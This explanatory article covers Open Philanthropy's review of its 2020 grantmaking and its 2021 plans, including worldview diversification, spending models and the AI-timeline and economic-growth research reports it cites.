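# Open Philanthropy's review "Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021"

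## How Open Philanthropy divided its money before 2021

*Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* is an annual review from Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that researches causes and advises wealthy donors on grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and then ran it, wrote the review. It was published on April 23, 2021, according to Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* (Coefficient Giving has been Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025). Karnofsky compared the year's work with the previous year's goals, reported over $200 million in recommended grants and some new research on the future of AI, and listed goals for 2021. The review is short and relies on terms, such as "near-termist" and "worldview investigations", that Karnofsky had explained in earlier posts.

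Most of the money came from a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page as it stood in 2025. The couple also pay Open Philanthropy's running costs. The reviews count "recommended" grants because the funders of Good Ventures make the final decision on how to allocate their capital. Other donors played a small part. In 2019 Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, agreed to let Open Philanthropy allocate some of his giving, at first around $5 million a year.

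The reviews also refer throughout to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded earlier. GiveWell recommends a short list of "top charities", mostly in global health, based on evidence of how much they achieve per dollar. Open Philanthropy developed alongside GiveWell and finished separating from it in 2017, but kept recommending large grants to GiveWell's top charities.

### Why there was no single scale

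If a donor who wants to do as much good as possible estimates every grant in one unit, such as years of life improved, and funds the best ones first, one or two very debatable assumptions end up deciding which grants get funded. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) showed this by comparing malaria prevention with campaigns to help hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make food companies give up caged eggs spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years of life, or one per cent spent.

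Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a human's would conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. For someone who values the human year 100 times as highly, the factor is still 100, and for someone who thinks hens don't matter, it is zero. The two uses of money do roughly equal good per dollar only if a hen's moral weight falls within a narrow range, so almost any weight would lead a donor to give nearly all the money to one of them.

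Counting future generations changes the calculation even more. In an Open Philanthropy update from January 2018, Karnofsky put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually come to think preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. His intuitions at the time leaned the other way. But even a 10% chance of a trillionfold increase multiplies the expected value by a hundred billion, which is enough to outweigh nearly everything else in the calculation.

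Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can mix facts, morals and views about method. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that seems highly plausible. In the 2018 update he named three:

- The longtermist worldview puts very high value on the long-term future. Its adherents judge grants by how far they improve the odds of good long-run outcomes for civilisation.
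- The near-termist, human-centric worldview looks at how much grants improve human lives over a shorter horizon, something like 50 years, and leaves animals out.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview has a similar horizon but gives most of the fish, birds and mammals that a donor could help at least 1% of the moral weight of a human.

Longtermists can also disagree about animals, but Karnofsky thought both sides would favour much the same grants in practice, so he treated them as one group.

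### Chickens, humans and buckets

The obvious reply is that a donor who is unsure should assign probabilities and take the average. Karnofsky's update works through this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. The expected moral weight of a chicken is then

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%.

At that weight, helping 200,000 chickens counts as much as helping 1,000 humans. All else being equal, a grant that helps 1,000 humans is better than one that helps 100,000 chickens but worse than one that helps 300,000.

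The result of this compromise depends on the choice of unit. The calculation above counts in human lives. If the unit is chicken lives instead, a human is worth about 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. With the same 50–50 uncertainty, the average is still astronomical, so helping humans always comes out ahead. Karnofsky found counting in human lives more intuitive, because someone who cares about animals does seem to see more at stake in the world, but he had no clear principle for preferring it.

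He also objected that some people leave animals out because they distrust explicit guesses about moral weight, and that averaging such guesses to settle their objection assumes the objection is wrong. On the practical side, he worried that a grantmaker devoted entirely to one small field would learn less and have less to offer other donors.

The complaint I find easiest to picture in money terms is about exceptional opportunities.

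Suppose a donor has $100 million to divide between cage-free campaigns, which improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and GiveWell's charities, which improve one human-year for every $500. If improving a chicken-year is valued at 0.5% as much as improving a human-year, the campaigns are worth 5 human-years per dollar and are 2,500 times as cost-effective. The donor then has a chance to improve 2 million human-years for $1 million, perhaps through a treatment for a rare disease. This grant is 1,000 times better than the usual human-centred grant, but at 2 human-years per dollar it is less than half as good as the campaigns. A donor who judged every grant on a single scale would turn it down. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

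In the 2016 post, Karnofsky also gave an argument for spreading money that doesn't depend on puzzles about units. He guessed that in many causes, past a certain point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, spreading the money evenly then yields 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all behind the best one yields 2 × 5 = 10. He conceded that this works only if the worldviews are roughly comparable in expected value. But the hen arithmetic produces factors of 100 to 10,000, and the longtermist arithmetic far larger ones, so the case for diversifying rests mostly on doubts about whether such factors mean anything.

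In 2018, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its available capital into "buckets", each with its own standards. Staff would compare a longtermist or near-termist grant with the last dollar that its own bucket would otherwise spend. They could then approve a grant without weighing benefits to hens against benefits to future generations, but would still face that comparison when deciding how large each bucket should be.

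Karnofsky had considerations but no formula for dividing money among worldviews. He called equal shares "blunt and unprincipled" and thought it better to give more to a worldview that seemed more plausible, or that had more at stake if it was correct. He also imagined advocates of each worldview striking bargains in which longtermist buckets would get more if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out higher than some agreed level, and near-termist buckets would get more if it turned out lower. Staff would record their own judgments on points like these, and summaries would go to the funders.

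### The tentative shares of 2018

Open Philanthropy provisionally thought it would probably recommend that at least 50% of all available capital go to the longtermist buckets combined. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that doesn't depend on exotic or speculative claims. In practice, this meant following GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky also expected policy work and scientific research to each receive at least $50 million a year for the next five years or more, partly to build expertise. Farm animal welfare would get a substantial amount, but the size was not specified. He warned that all of this could easily change.

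The percentages are shares of all the capital, to be spent over many years, not of any one year's budget. Karnofsky thought that peak giving could be ten or more years away. The GiveWell share is an example of how much a single year's giving could differ from these percentages. Open Philanthropy split that 10% share into 5% of each year's total giving and 5% of all capital. GiveWell could draw on the capital portion quickly or slowly, and it chose a pace that would exhaust it in about five years, which led to $75 million for the top charities in 2017.

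The 2017 grants that Karnofsky itemised in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* add up to roughly $230 million. About $90 million, or nearly 40%, went to GiveWell's top charities and to newer projects that GiveWell was incubating. AI risk received about $40 million, including $30 million in one grant to OpenAI. Together, AI risk, biosecurity, effective altruism (the movement to do good as effectively as possible) and other global risks received a little over $70 million, or about 30%. Even if all of those grants count as longtermist, the longtermist share was well below half, which was consistent with the plan.

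### Holding giving level

Open Philanthropy did not plan to increase its spending quickly. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, it expected to gain a lot from clearer thinking about worldviews before it raised annual giving much further. A year later Karnofsky wrote that a large increase could be several years or more away, and that in the meantime the organisation would hire, improve its operations and work on priorities. Open Philanthropy expected to give longtermist work a large allocation eventually, but this work was "generally less shovel-ready" than near-termist work. A mistaken expansion would also be hard to reverse, because a grantmaker finds it much easier to raise a cause's budget than to cut it.

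Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Open Philanthropy chose in 2018 to err on the side of holding money in reserve. It hired five full-time research staff that year and planned to "avoid major growth in our total giving" in 2019. The headline figures of "well over $100 million" for 2018 and "over $200 million" for 2019 overstate the growth in giving, because the 2018 figure leaves out about $70 million for GiveWell's top charities and incubation grants, whereas the 2019 figure includes the support for top charities.

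### Worldview investigations

The new research staff were to work on what Open Philanthropy called worldview investigations. They would identify debatable beliefs on which its choice of causes depended, examine both sides, and write up the arguments so that outsiders could criticise them. Karnofsky's example was the belief that there is a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036. He said it would be a major benefit if the work changed minds at Open Philanthropy or among people who disagreed with it.

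In May 2016, Karnofsky defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

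Karnofsky acknowledged that the evidence for this belief was thin. Surveys of AI researchers supported it, but he suspected that the respondents were answering off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with a few technical advisers, chiefly Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were friends of his and fairly early in their careers. Readers could not check his view because it came from many undocumented conversations. The belief still affected funding. Karnofsky wrote that without it, AI risk would probably have remained a focus area, but with a lower priority. In the 2018 update, he also argued that if Open Philanthropy's views on transformative AI were right, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future, which was a reason to give the longtermist buckets more money.

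Progress was slow because the questions cut across several fields and matched the methods of none, Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, published in May 2020. An analyst had to become familiar with several large literatures without becoming expert in any, collect comments from experts, and keep deciding which sub-questions to study in depth. The closest thing to a finished public example was a 2017 report on which animals merit moral concern, but its author had not been comfortable publishing rough guesses at their relative moral weights. The team had begun with several questions about AI risk but kept only one, whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. By spring 2020 it had three reports on that question in late drafts.

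### What remained open in 2020

A majority of capital for longtermist giving was still "reasonably likely", but Karnofsky now also expected annual near-termist giving to rise significantly at some point. He listed three plans that Open Philanthropy still needed:

- how to divide capital between near-termist and longtermist giving;
- how to set priorities among longtermist causes;
- how to set priorities among near-termist causes.

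The AI research was crucial for dividing capital and setting longtermist priorities, but much less useful for choosing near-termist causes. Alexander Berger, who later became chief executive, was building a separate team to find out whether Open Philanthropy could fund a significant amount of near-termist work that was more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend over $200 million across its main causes and GiveWell's top charities, and hoped to finish the three AI reports. It also wanted a process for evaluating its own impact that was sound enough to start hiring for, while general hiring and outreach to other donors would remain low priorities. By the following spring, it hoped to have a working model of how much to give each year to GiveWell's top charities and other near-termist causes. Karnofsky set no goal for a similar model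 of longtermist spending, and no date for deciding how to divide money between near-termist and longtermist causes.

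## What the review reported for 2020 and planned for 2021

Karnofsky quoted each goal from the previous year's review and wrote the result underneath. The review came out in April 2021, nearly a third of the way through the year the plans were for.

| Area | Goal for 2020 | Result | Plan for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Over $200 million | Over $200 million | Over $200 million |
| Worldview investigations | Finish three AI reports | Three AI reports public, plus one on economic growth | At least two more reports, on AI timelines and risks |
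| Near-termist research | A working model of annual giving | Model in use but unpublished | Share the model; start searches for programme officers in several new causes |
| Hiring | Not a major focus | Nine new staff | Fill open positions |
| Impact evaluation | A process sound enough to start hiring | Put off | No significant progress expected |
| Other donors | Low priority | Low priority | Low priority |

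Open Philanthropy met most of these goals, though some were easy to meet. It had already recommended over $200 million in 2019, and Karnofsky gave no exact total for 2020. The minimum for 2021 was the same and also turned out to be low. Karnofsky and Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Open Philanthropy had recommended over $400 million in 2021.

The AI reports were a harder goal and came out gradually. Open Philanthropy announced Joseph Carlsmith's report on the computing power of the brain in September 2020 and Tom Davidson's on artificial general intelligence in late March 2021, four weeks before the review. Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines was public as a draft. The team then turned to the risks that transformative AI might pose and what they meant for current priorities. It also did some near-termist work, such as updating the economic value Open Philanthropy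 assigned to a disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death).

Impact evaluation was the one area where Open Philanthropy clearly fell short of its plans. Karnofsky attributed this to staff changes and a decision to give the search for new causes higher priority. Open Philanthropy was therefore preparing to enter new fields without the larger team it had wanted for measuring what its existing grants achieved. The candidate fields so far included South Asian air quality, global health research and education in low-income countries, all near-termist.

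Outreach to other donors stayed limited, but staff worked with outside donors in mature areas, especially criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where programme officers saw more promising grants than their budgets could cover.

### The AI, biosecurity and effective altruism grants

Karnofsky named two institutions among the year's highlights in AI, including the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended $11,955,246 over five years, a figure it last amended in April 2024, for the centre to expand its research and student training on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the award date as January 2021.

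The other was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies affect national and international security. Open Philanthropy had paid for its launch in 2019. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Luke Muehlhauser cited CSET as an example of a grantee that could improve the advice governments get on AI, particularly on technological competition between great powers. Open Philanthropy dates its renewed support for CSET to January 2021 too, and later gave it another $38.9 million over three years.

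The two most prominent AI grants in the review of 2020 probably date from the first weeks of 2021. Open Philanthropy had earlier counted the January 2019 grant that launched CSET in its review of 2018.

The remaining AI highlights were smaller. Several grants were for research on adversarial robustness, or keeping an AI system's answers correct when someone deliberately alters its input to fool it. Aleksander Madry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $1,430,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University received $330,000 over the same period. Open Philanthropy also lists two grants for robustness research at the University of Tübingen, $590,000 for Wieland Brendel's work and $300,000 for Matthias Hein's.

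Open Philanthropy chose 10 machine learning researchers from more than 380 applicants for the 2020 class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship and paid for their doctoral study. It looked for technical ability, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects central to their research. The class cost about $2.3 million over five years.

The largest highlighted biosecurity grant with a listed amount was $8 million for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2.97 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and $1.86 million for master's and doctoral students at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Karnofsky separately listed the grants made in response to COVID-19, which included funding for a Stanford University test of an antiviral drug and for 1Day Sooner, which represents people willing to be deliberately infected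 in vaccine trials.

The main effective altruism grants went to three organisations. Good Ventures gave $3.47 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups, and $2.89 million to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, received $3.3 million.

### The spending model

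Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to know how quickly to increase its giving. Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta, one of the nine new staff, built a model to answer this for near-termist causes by comparing the good done by spending money now with the good done by saving it. Karnofsky listed four of the inputs:

- how quickly opportunities get worse as Open Philanthropy spends more within a year;
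- how fast opportunities decline over time as the world improves;
- how fast other donors increase their spending;
- the return Open Philanthropy expects on its assets.

If grant opportunities get much worse as more is spent within a year, that is a reason to spread spending over many years. It is better to spend early if the world is improving fast or other donors are about to take the best grants. High investment returns favour waiting.

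Since nobody knows these numbers precisely, Favaloro and Gupta used a Monte Carlo method. In this method, a computer randomly picks a value for each uncertain input, calculates how much good different spending plans would do, and repeats this many times. The modeller can then look for a plan that does well on average, rather than one based on a single best guess.

An invented example with two years and made-up numbers shows how the inputs interact. A donor has $100 million. The good done each year equals the square root of that year's spending in millions, so each extra dollar does less than the one before. Good done in the second year counts for 0.9 as much, because some of the best opportunities will have gone. Savings earn 7%. If the donor spends *x* million in the first year, the total good is

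√*x* + 0.9 × √(1.07 × (100 − *x*)).

The total is highest when the last dollar does equal good whether the donor spends it or saves it. At that point

(100 − *x*) / *x* = 0.9² × 1.07 ≈ 0.867,

so *x* is about 53.6. The donor spends $53.6 million at once and saves $46.4 million, which grows to $49.7 million for the second year. With a 15% return, first-year spending falls to about $51.8 million.

More than doubling the return thus moves the answer by less than $2 million, because under the square root, concentrating spending in either year does less good than spreading it. If the good done were proportional to spending, the donor would do best to spend everything in one year. At a 7% return, a dollar saved would be worth 0.9 × 1.07 = 0.963 of a dollar spent now, so the donor should spend everything immediately. At 15% it would be worth 1.035, so the donor should save everything.

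In the simplest possible version of the Monte Carlo step, a donor thinks returns of 7% and 15% are equally likely and has to choose a first-year figure before finding out which is right. The best figure is then about $52.7 million. Favaloro and Gupta varied more inputs and planned for a much longer future, so their results could have been far more sensitive to the return on assets than this example is.

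The model informed Open Philanthropy's decision to allocate $100 million to GiveWell's top charities for 2020, up from $75 million in 2017. The decision also reflected GiveWell's preference for funding to grow gradually, at least in the near term, rather than jump to a higher level and stay there, because GiveWell expected to find more cost-effective opportunities in the coming years. Favaloro and Gupta had not yet published the model, so readers could not tell how much of the $100 million was due to the model and how much to GiveWell's preference.

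### The missing longtermist figures

Karnofsky asked how quickly giving should grow overall, but described a model only for near-termist giving. The review gives no total for longtermist grants in 2020 and no target for AI grants in 2021. The only sum that includes longtermist grants is the $200 million floor, which also covers criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research and GiveWell's charities. The review does not mention the provisional 2018 plan to give longtermist work at least half of all capital.

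He did not explain the gap. One likely reason is that a model like Favaloro and Gupta's needs an estimate of how much good an extra dollar does. GiveWell produces such estimates for health charities, but nobody had anything comparable for AI safety research.

Grant listings from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures for January to May 2020 show about $13 million in AI grants. More than half of this was a $7.7 million grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. The next largest amounts were $2.3 million for the AI Fellows and $1.6 million for Ought, which works on using machine learning to support human reasoning. Over the same months, the listings show about $17 million for biosecurity, about $10.5 million for effective altruism, and $3 million to Rutgers University for modelling the climate after a nuclear war.

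On the broadest definition of longtermist, that comes to at least $43 million, about a fifth of $200 million. This figure is a minimum because it leaves out most of the year. It also includes some money that donors with other views might have given, such as emergency grants for COVID-19.

The AI figure depends heavily on the choice of dates. The highlights Karnofsky named total about $17 million even without CSET, but they overlap with the $13 million above only in the $2.3 million for the fellows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received the largest AI grant in those months but is not among the 2020 highlights. Both it and Ought were highlights of the 2019 review, so Open Philanthropy may have counted their early-2020 grants towards 2019.

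The same difficulty applies to GiveWell's money. Good Ventures dates $33.9 million for the Malaria Consortium to February 2020, two months after Open Philanthropy announced its allocation for 2019, so adding up the database by calendar year would probably mix two allocations.

Multi-year grants distort the figures further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that its $7.7 million was for two years and that $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo. Spread evenly over their terms, the MIRI and fellowship grants come to about $4.3 million a year instead of $10 million. The five-year grant that launched CSET still funded work in 2020 but adds nothing to that year's total. Grant labels can also mislead. According to a note under *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a compilation of public grant records, the downloadable database keeps only one label per grant, so some AI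 grants appear there only as "Longtermism".

Averaging over several years removes much of this noise. Benjamin Todd did so in an article for 80,000 Hours, using Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 and adding guesses for other donors. He estimated that donors connected with effective altruism gave $40 million a year to reducing AI risk, $41 million to biosecurity, $26 million to effective altruism and related research, and about $13 million to other long-term causes. He guessed that $30 million of this came from other donors, which leaves roughly $90 million a year from Open Philanthropy, or 35% of the $260 million he counted for it.

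The three-year average is the better guide to the usual split, although a few very large grants still affect it strongly. In Todd's figures, AI and biosecurity are almost level. NunoSempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, charted Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks by year and found AI ahead in most years, though biosecurity was ahead in early 2020.

### Giving now or later

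In July 2021, Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to causes associated with effective altruism, but warned that the figure could easily be off by $10 billion. They were giving away around $420 million a year, which Todd called just over 1% of the capital, though it is about 0.9% on his numbers. When organisers asked leaders of the movement in 2020 how much of their capital donors should aim to give each year, the median answer was 3%.

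Todd put the capital of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy at $22.5 billion and the three-year average of their grants at about $240 million a year, or 1.1% of that capital. At 3%, they would have given $675 million a year.

The percentage was so low partly because the capital had grown. Forbes put Dustin Moskovitz's wealth at $8 billion in 2015 and $25 billion in 2021, while Open Philanthropy had kept its grants between $200 million and $300 million a year since 2017. Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give away everything within their lifetimes, and Todd thought they would need to give about $1 billion a year fairly soon to do so.

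Todd took these figures as a modest reason to give faster, but he called the argument fairly weak by itself because the quality of the available grants and the donors' ability to choose well also matter. In early 2020, he had thought longtermist donors were giving closer to 3% of their capital, which left it unclear whether they should speed up or slow down. His total included $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Without that money, the donors were giving about 1.4%, still less than half of what the leaders had suggested.

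Todd acknowledged that donors can have good reasons to wait. They learn more about where to give, can build up their capacity to make grants, and earn returns on their savings. He was sceptical about the returns, at least for this portfolio, because American technology shares were already so expensive that he felt uneasy projecting more than 1–5% a year.

Capacity was the more serious constraint. Todd illustrated this with what he called "semi-made-up numbers" for 2021, which assumed $50 billion in capital and 7,500 committed people. If donors employed 30% of those people at $100,000 each, salaries would cost $225 million a year, while the capital could generate $1 billion a year indefinitely. His equivalent numbers for 2015 were $75 million in salaries and $200 million in income. Todd concluded that people who could evaluate grants, run big projects or think of good ways to spend large sums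 had probably become scarcer relative to the money.

That shortage is a reason to wait only if the donor uses the time to find and train such people. Open Philanthropy had said it was holding its spending level partly because it needed to build staff, yet it made hiring a low priority for 2020 and set no hiring target for 2021. The new programme officers it planned to look for would work on near-termist causes.

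## The four research reports on AI and growth that the review cites

The AI reports that Karnofsky listed in the review gave outsiders a way to check his 2016 guess that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation the human brain does, and Ajeya Cotra used his estimate to work out when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system. Tom Davidson relied on almost nothing known about AI except how long people had been trying to build it. The fourth report, by David Roodman, is about economic growth over 12,000 years and bears on AI less directly.

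### The brain's computing power

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. Carlsmith counted computation in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

The first method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate one signal, imitating the whole brain takes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The second method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. The third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy consumption and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. The fourth compares how much information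 moves within brains and computers.

Carlsmith concluded that hardware performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Cotra examined how much computation it would take to produce that software by training.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central figure for the brain and multiplied it by ten, partly because AI designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than evolution's. A transformative model would then run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Training costs far more than running, because the computer has to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over a huge number of examples. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

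training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to do about as much as a person does in a second. *P* is the number of parameters, which Cotra put at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. *K* × *P*ᵅ is the number of data points the model has to learn from. She set α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.

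*H* is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds it takes to get one useful piece of feedback. With a horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's central estimate corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ data points:

10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

Lengthening the horizon to a year raises the estimate about a millionfold, before any other adjustment. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

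A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, and one that handles customer service calls gets it within minutes. Cotra expected such models to do a lot of useful work. But she thought, to transform the economy, a single model would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution had presumably selected animals for efficient learning over generations lasting months or years. Developers might need similarly long trials to tell which of two slightly different models learned better.

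There are ways around this. People can reward a step that looks likely to help later, just as adults praise children for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Cotra therefore kept three versions of the neural network estimate, and added three other estimates with different biological starting points.

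| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP, using 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation over 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Feedback every 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes; feedback every 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
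| Long-horizon neural network | Feedback every 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then multiplied this by about 1,000 because AI systems need far more experience than people do. She also ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the amount DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, and assigned lower probability to values up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computing were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, or at least made a great deal of money from something close to it.

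For the evolution estimate, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm. About 10²¹ such animals, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, would perform a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. She had spent little time on this estimate. Her weights were also rough judgments, and she expected other people's to differ.

### When the computing becomes affordable

The requirements in the table are for 2020 algorithms. To turn them into dates, Cotra needed three trends, which Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out:

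- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would double every two years until 2040, then more slowly, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years.

A rough calculation for 2040 combines these. Spending reaches about $180 billion. Cotra's 2020 figure of around 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar grows to 2.6 × 10¹⁹, so the money buys about 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given task every three years, that amount will do as much in 2040 as 100 times more compute, or nearly 5 × 10³² FLOP, would have done in 2020. This is well above the short-horizon median but well below the medium-horizon one.

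Cotra's model used full probability distributions instead of medians. It gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These probabilities could not exceed 90%, because the model assumed no transformative AI this century if none of the anchors was large enough. Affordable computing doesn't guarantee that anyone has the data or has solved the engineering problems, but there might also be cheaper routes to transformative AI that the model left out. Cotra's overall median was 2050.

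According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra's model gave a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031. That supported Karnofsky's 2016 guess, which had put the 10% mark at 2036. When Cotra posted the draft for comment as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### Forecasting from a record of failure

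*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) forecasts timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI) without relying on a theory of brains or computing. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to have a human do it. Researchers had been working towards AGI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956.

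The model treats AGI as the outcome of a sequence of trials, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. In the simplest version, each year is one trial. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is

1/(*N* + *n*).

Davidson chose the starting chance of AGI by looking at other ambitious research goals, which is why he called the prior "semi-informative". Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who knows nothing about the trials, would have set *N* at 2 and implied an implausibly high 50% chance of AGI in the first year.

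Take *N* = 300. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures in a row is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379.

The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Over 80 years, the same calculation gives 1 − 363/443, or about 18%. Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort and computing power instead of years. The final central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range of 5–35%.

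The choice of *N* alone can produce most of that range. Setting it at 100 gives 33% by 2100, and setting it at 1,000 gives 7%. The method is a useful starting point, particularly for answering the view that AGI this century would be so strange that only overwhelming evidence could make it worth considering. It is a poor way to track developments since 2020, because the calendar version counts the six years since then as six more failures and lowers the next year's chance from 1/364 to 1/370, however much AI improved.

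### Growth that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. An economy that grows exponentially takes the same time to double whatever its size. Over the very long run, the world economy has taken less and less time, so Roodman used a model in which the growth rate itself can rise as the economy gets bigger. His version includes random shocks. Without them, the core of the model is

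d*Y*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*¹⁺ᴮ,

where *Y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, every doubling of the economy also raises its growth rate.

If *B* is 1 and the economy is growing at 3% a year, output takes about 17 years to double, then about 8 to double again, then about 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into about 33 years, when output becomes infinite. With a smaller positive *B*, output still becomes infinite, but later.

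*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that Roodman's fitted model implies a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. The model's prediction of infinite output can't be literally true, because real economies run out of resources. The equation shows only that the past pattern of growth cannot continue indefinitely.

Roodman recalled a discouraging precedent in the same post. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. By the time Roodman wrote, the forecast was far off track because population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fallen by half.

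In a later report on growth, on Coefficient Giving's site, Davidson suggests why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, richer societies began to have fewer children, which broke this feedback loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could do people's work might restore the loop, because output could then pay for more AI "workers". Roodman's curve is best read as a rough picture of what could follow such a change. It is little help in predicting when the change will come, because its dates assume that the historical acceleration never really stopped.

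### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected Cotra's approach altogether. Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments the most persuasive. One was that biological anchors are no guide, because brains and AI systems turn computation into intelligence so differently. The other was that AI advances through unpredictable paradigm shifts, which a steady rate of algorithmic improvement cannot capture.

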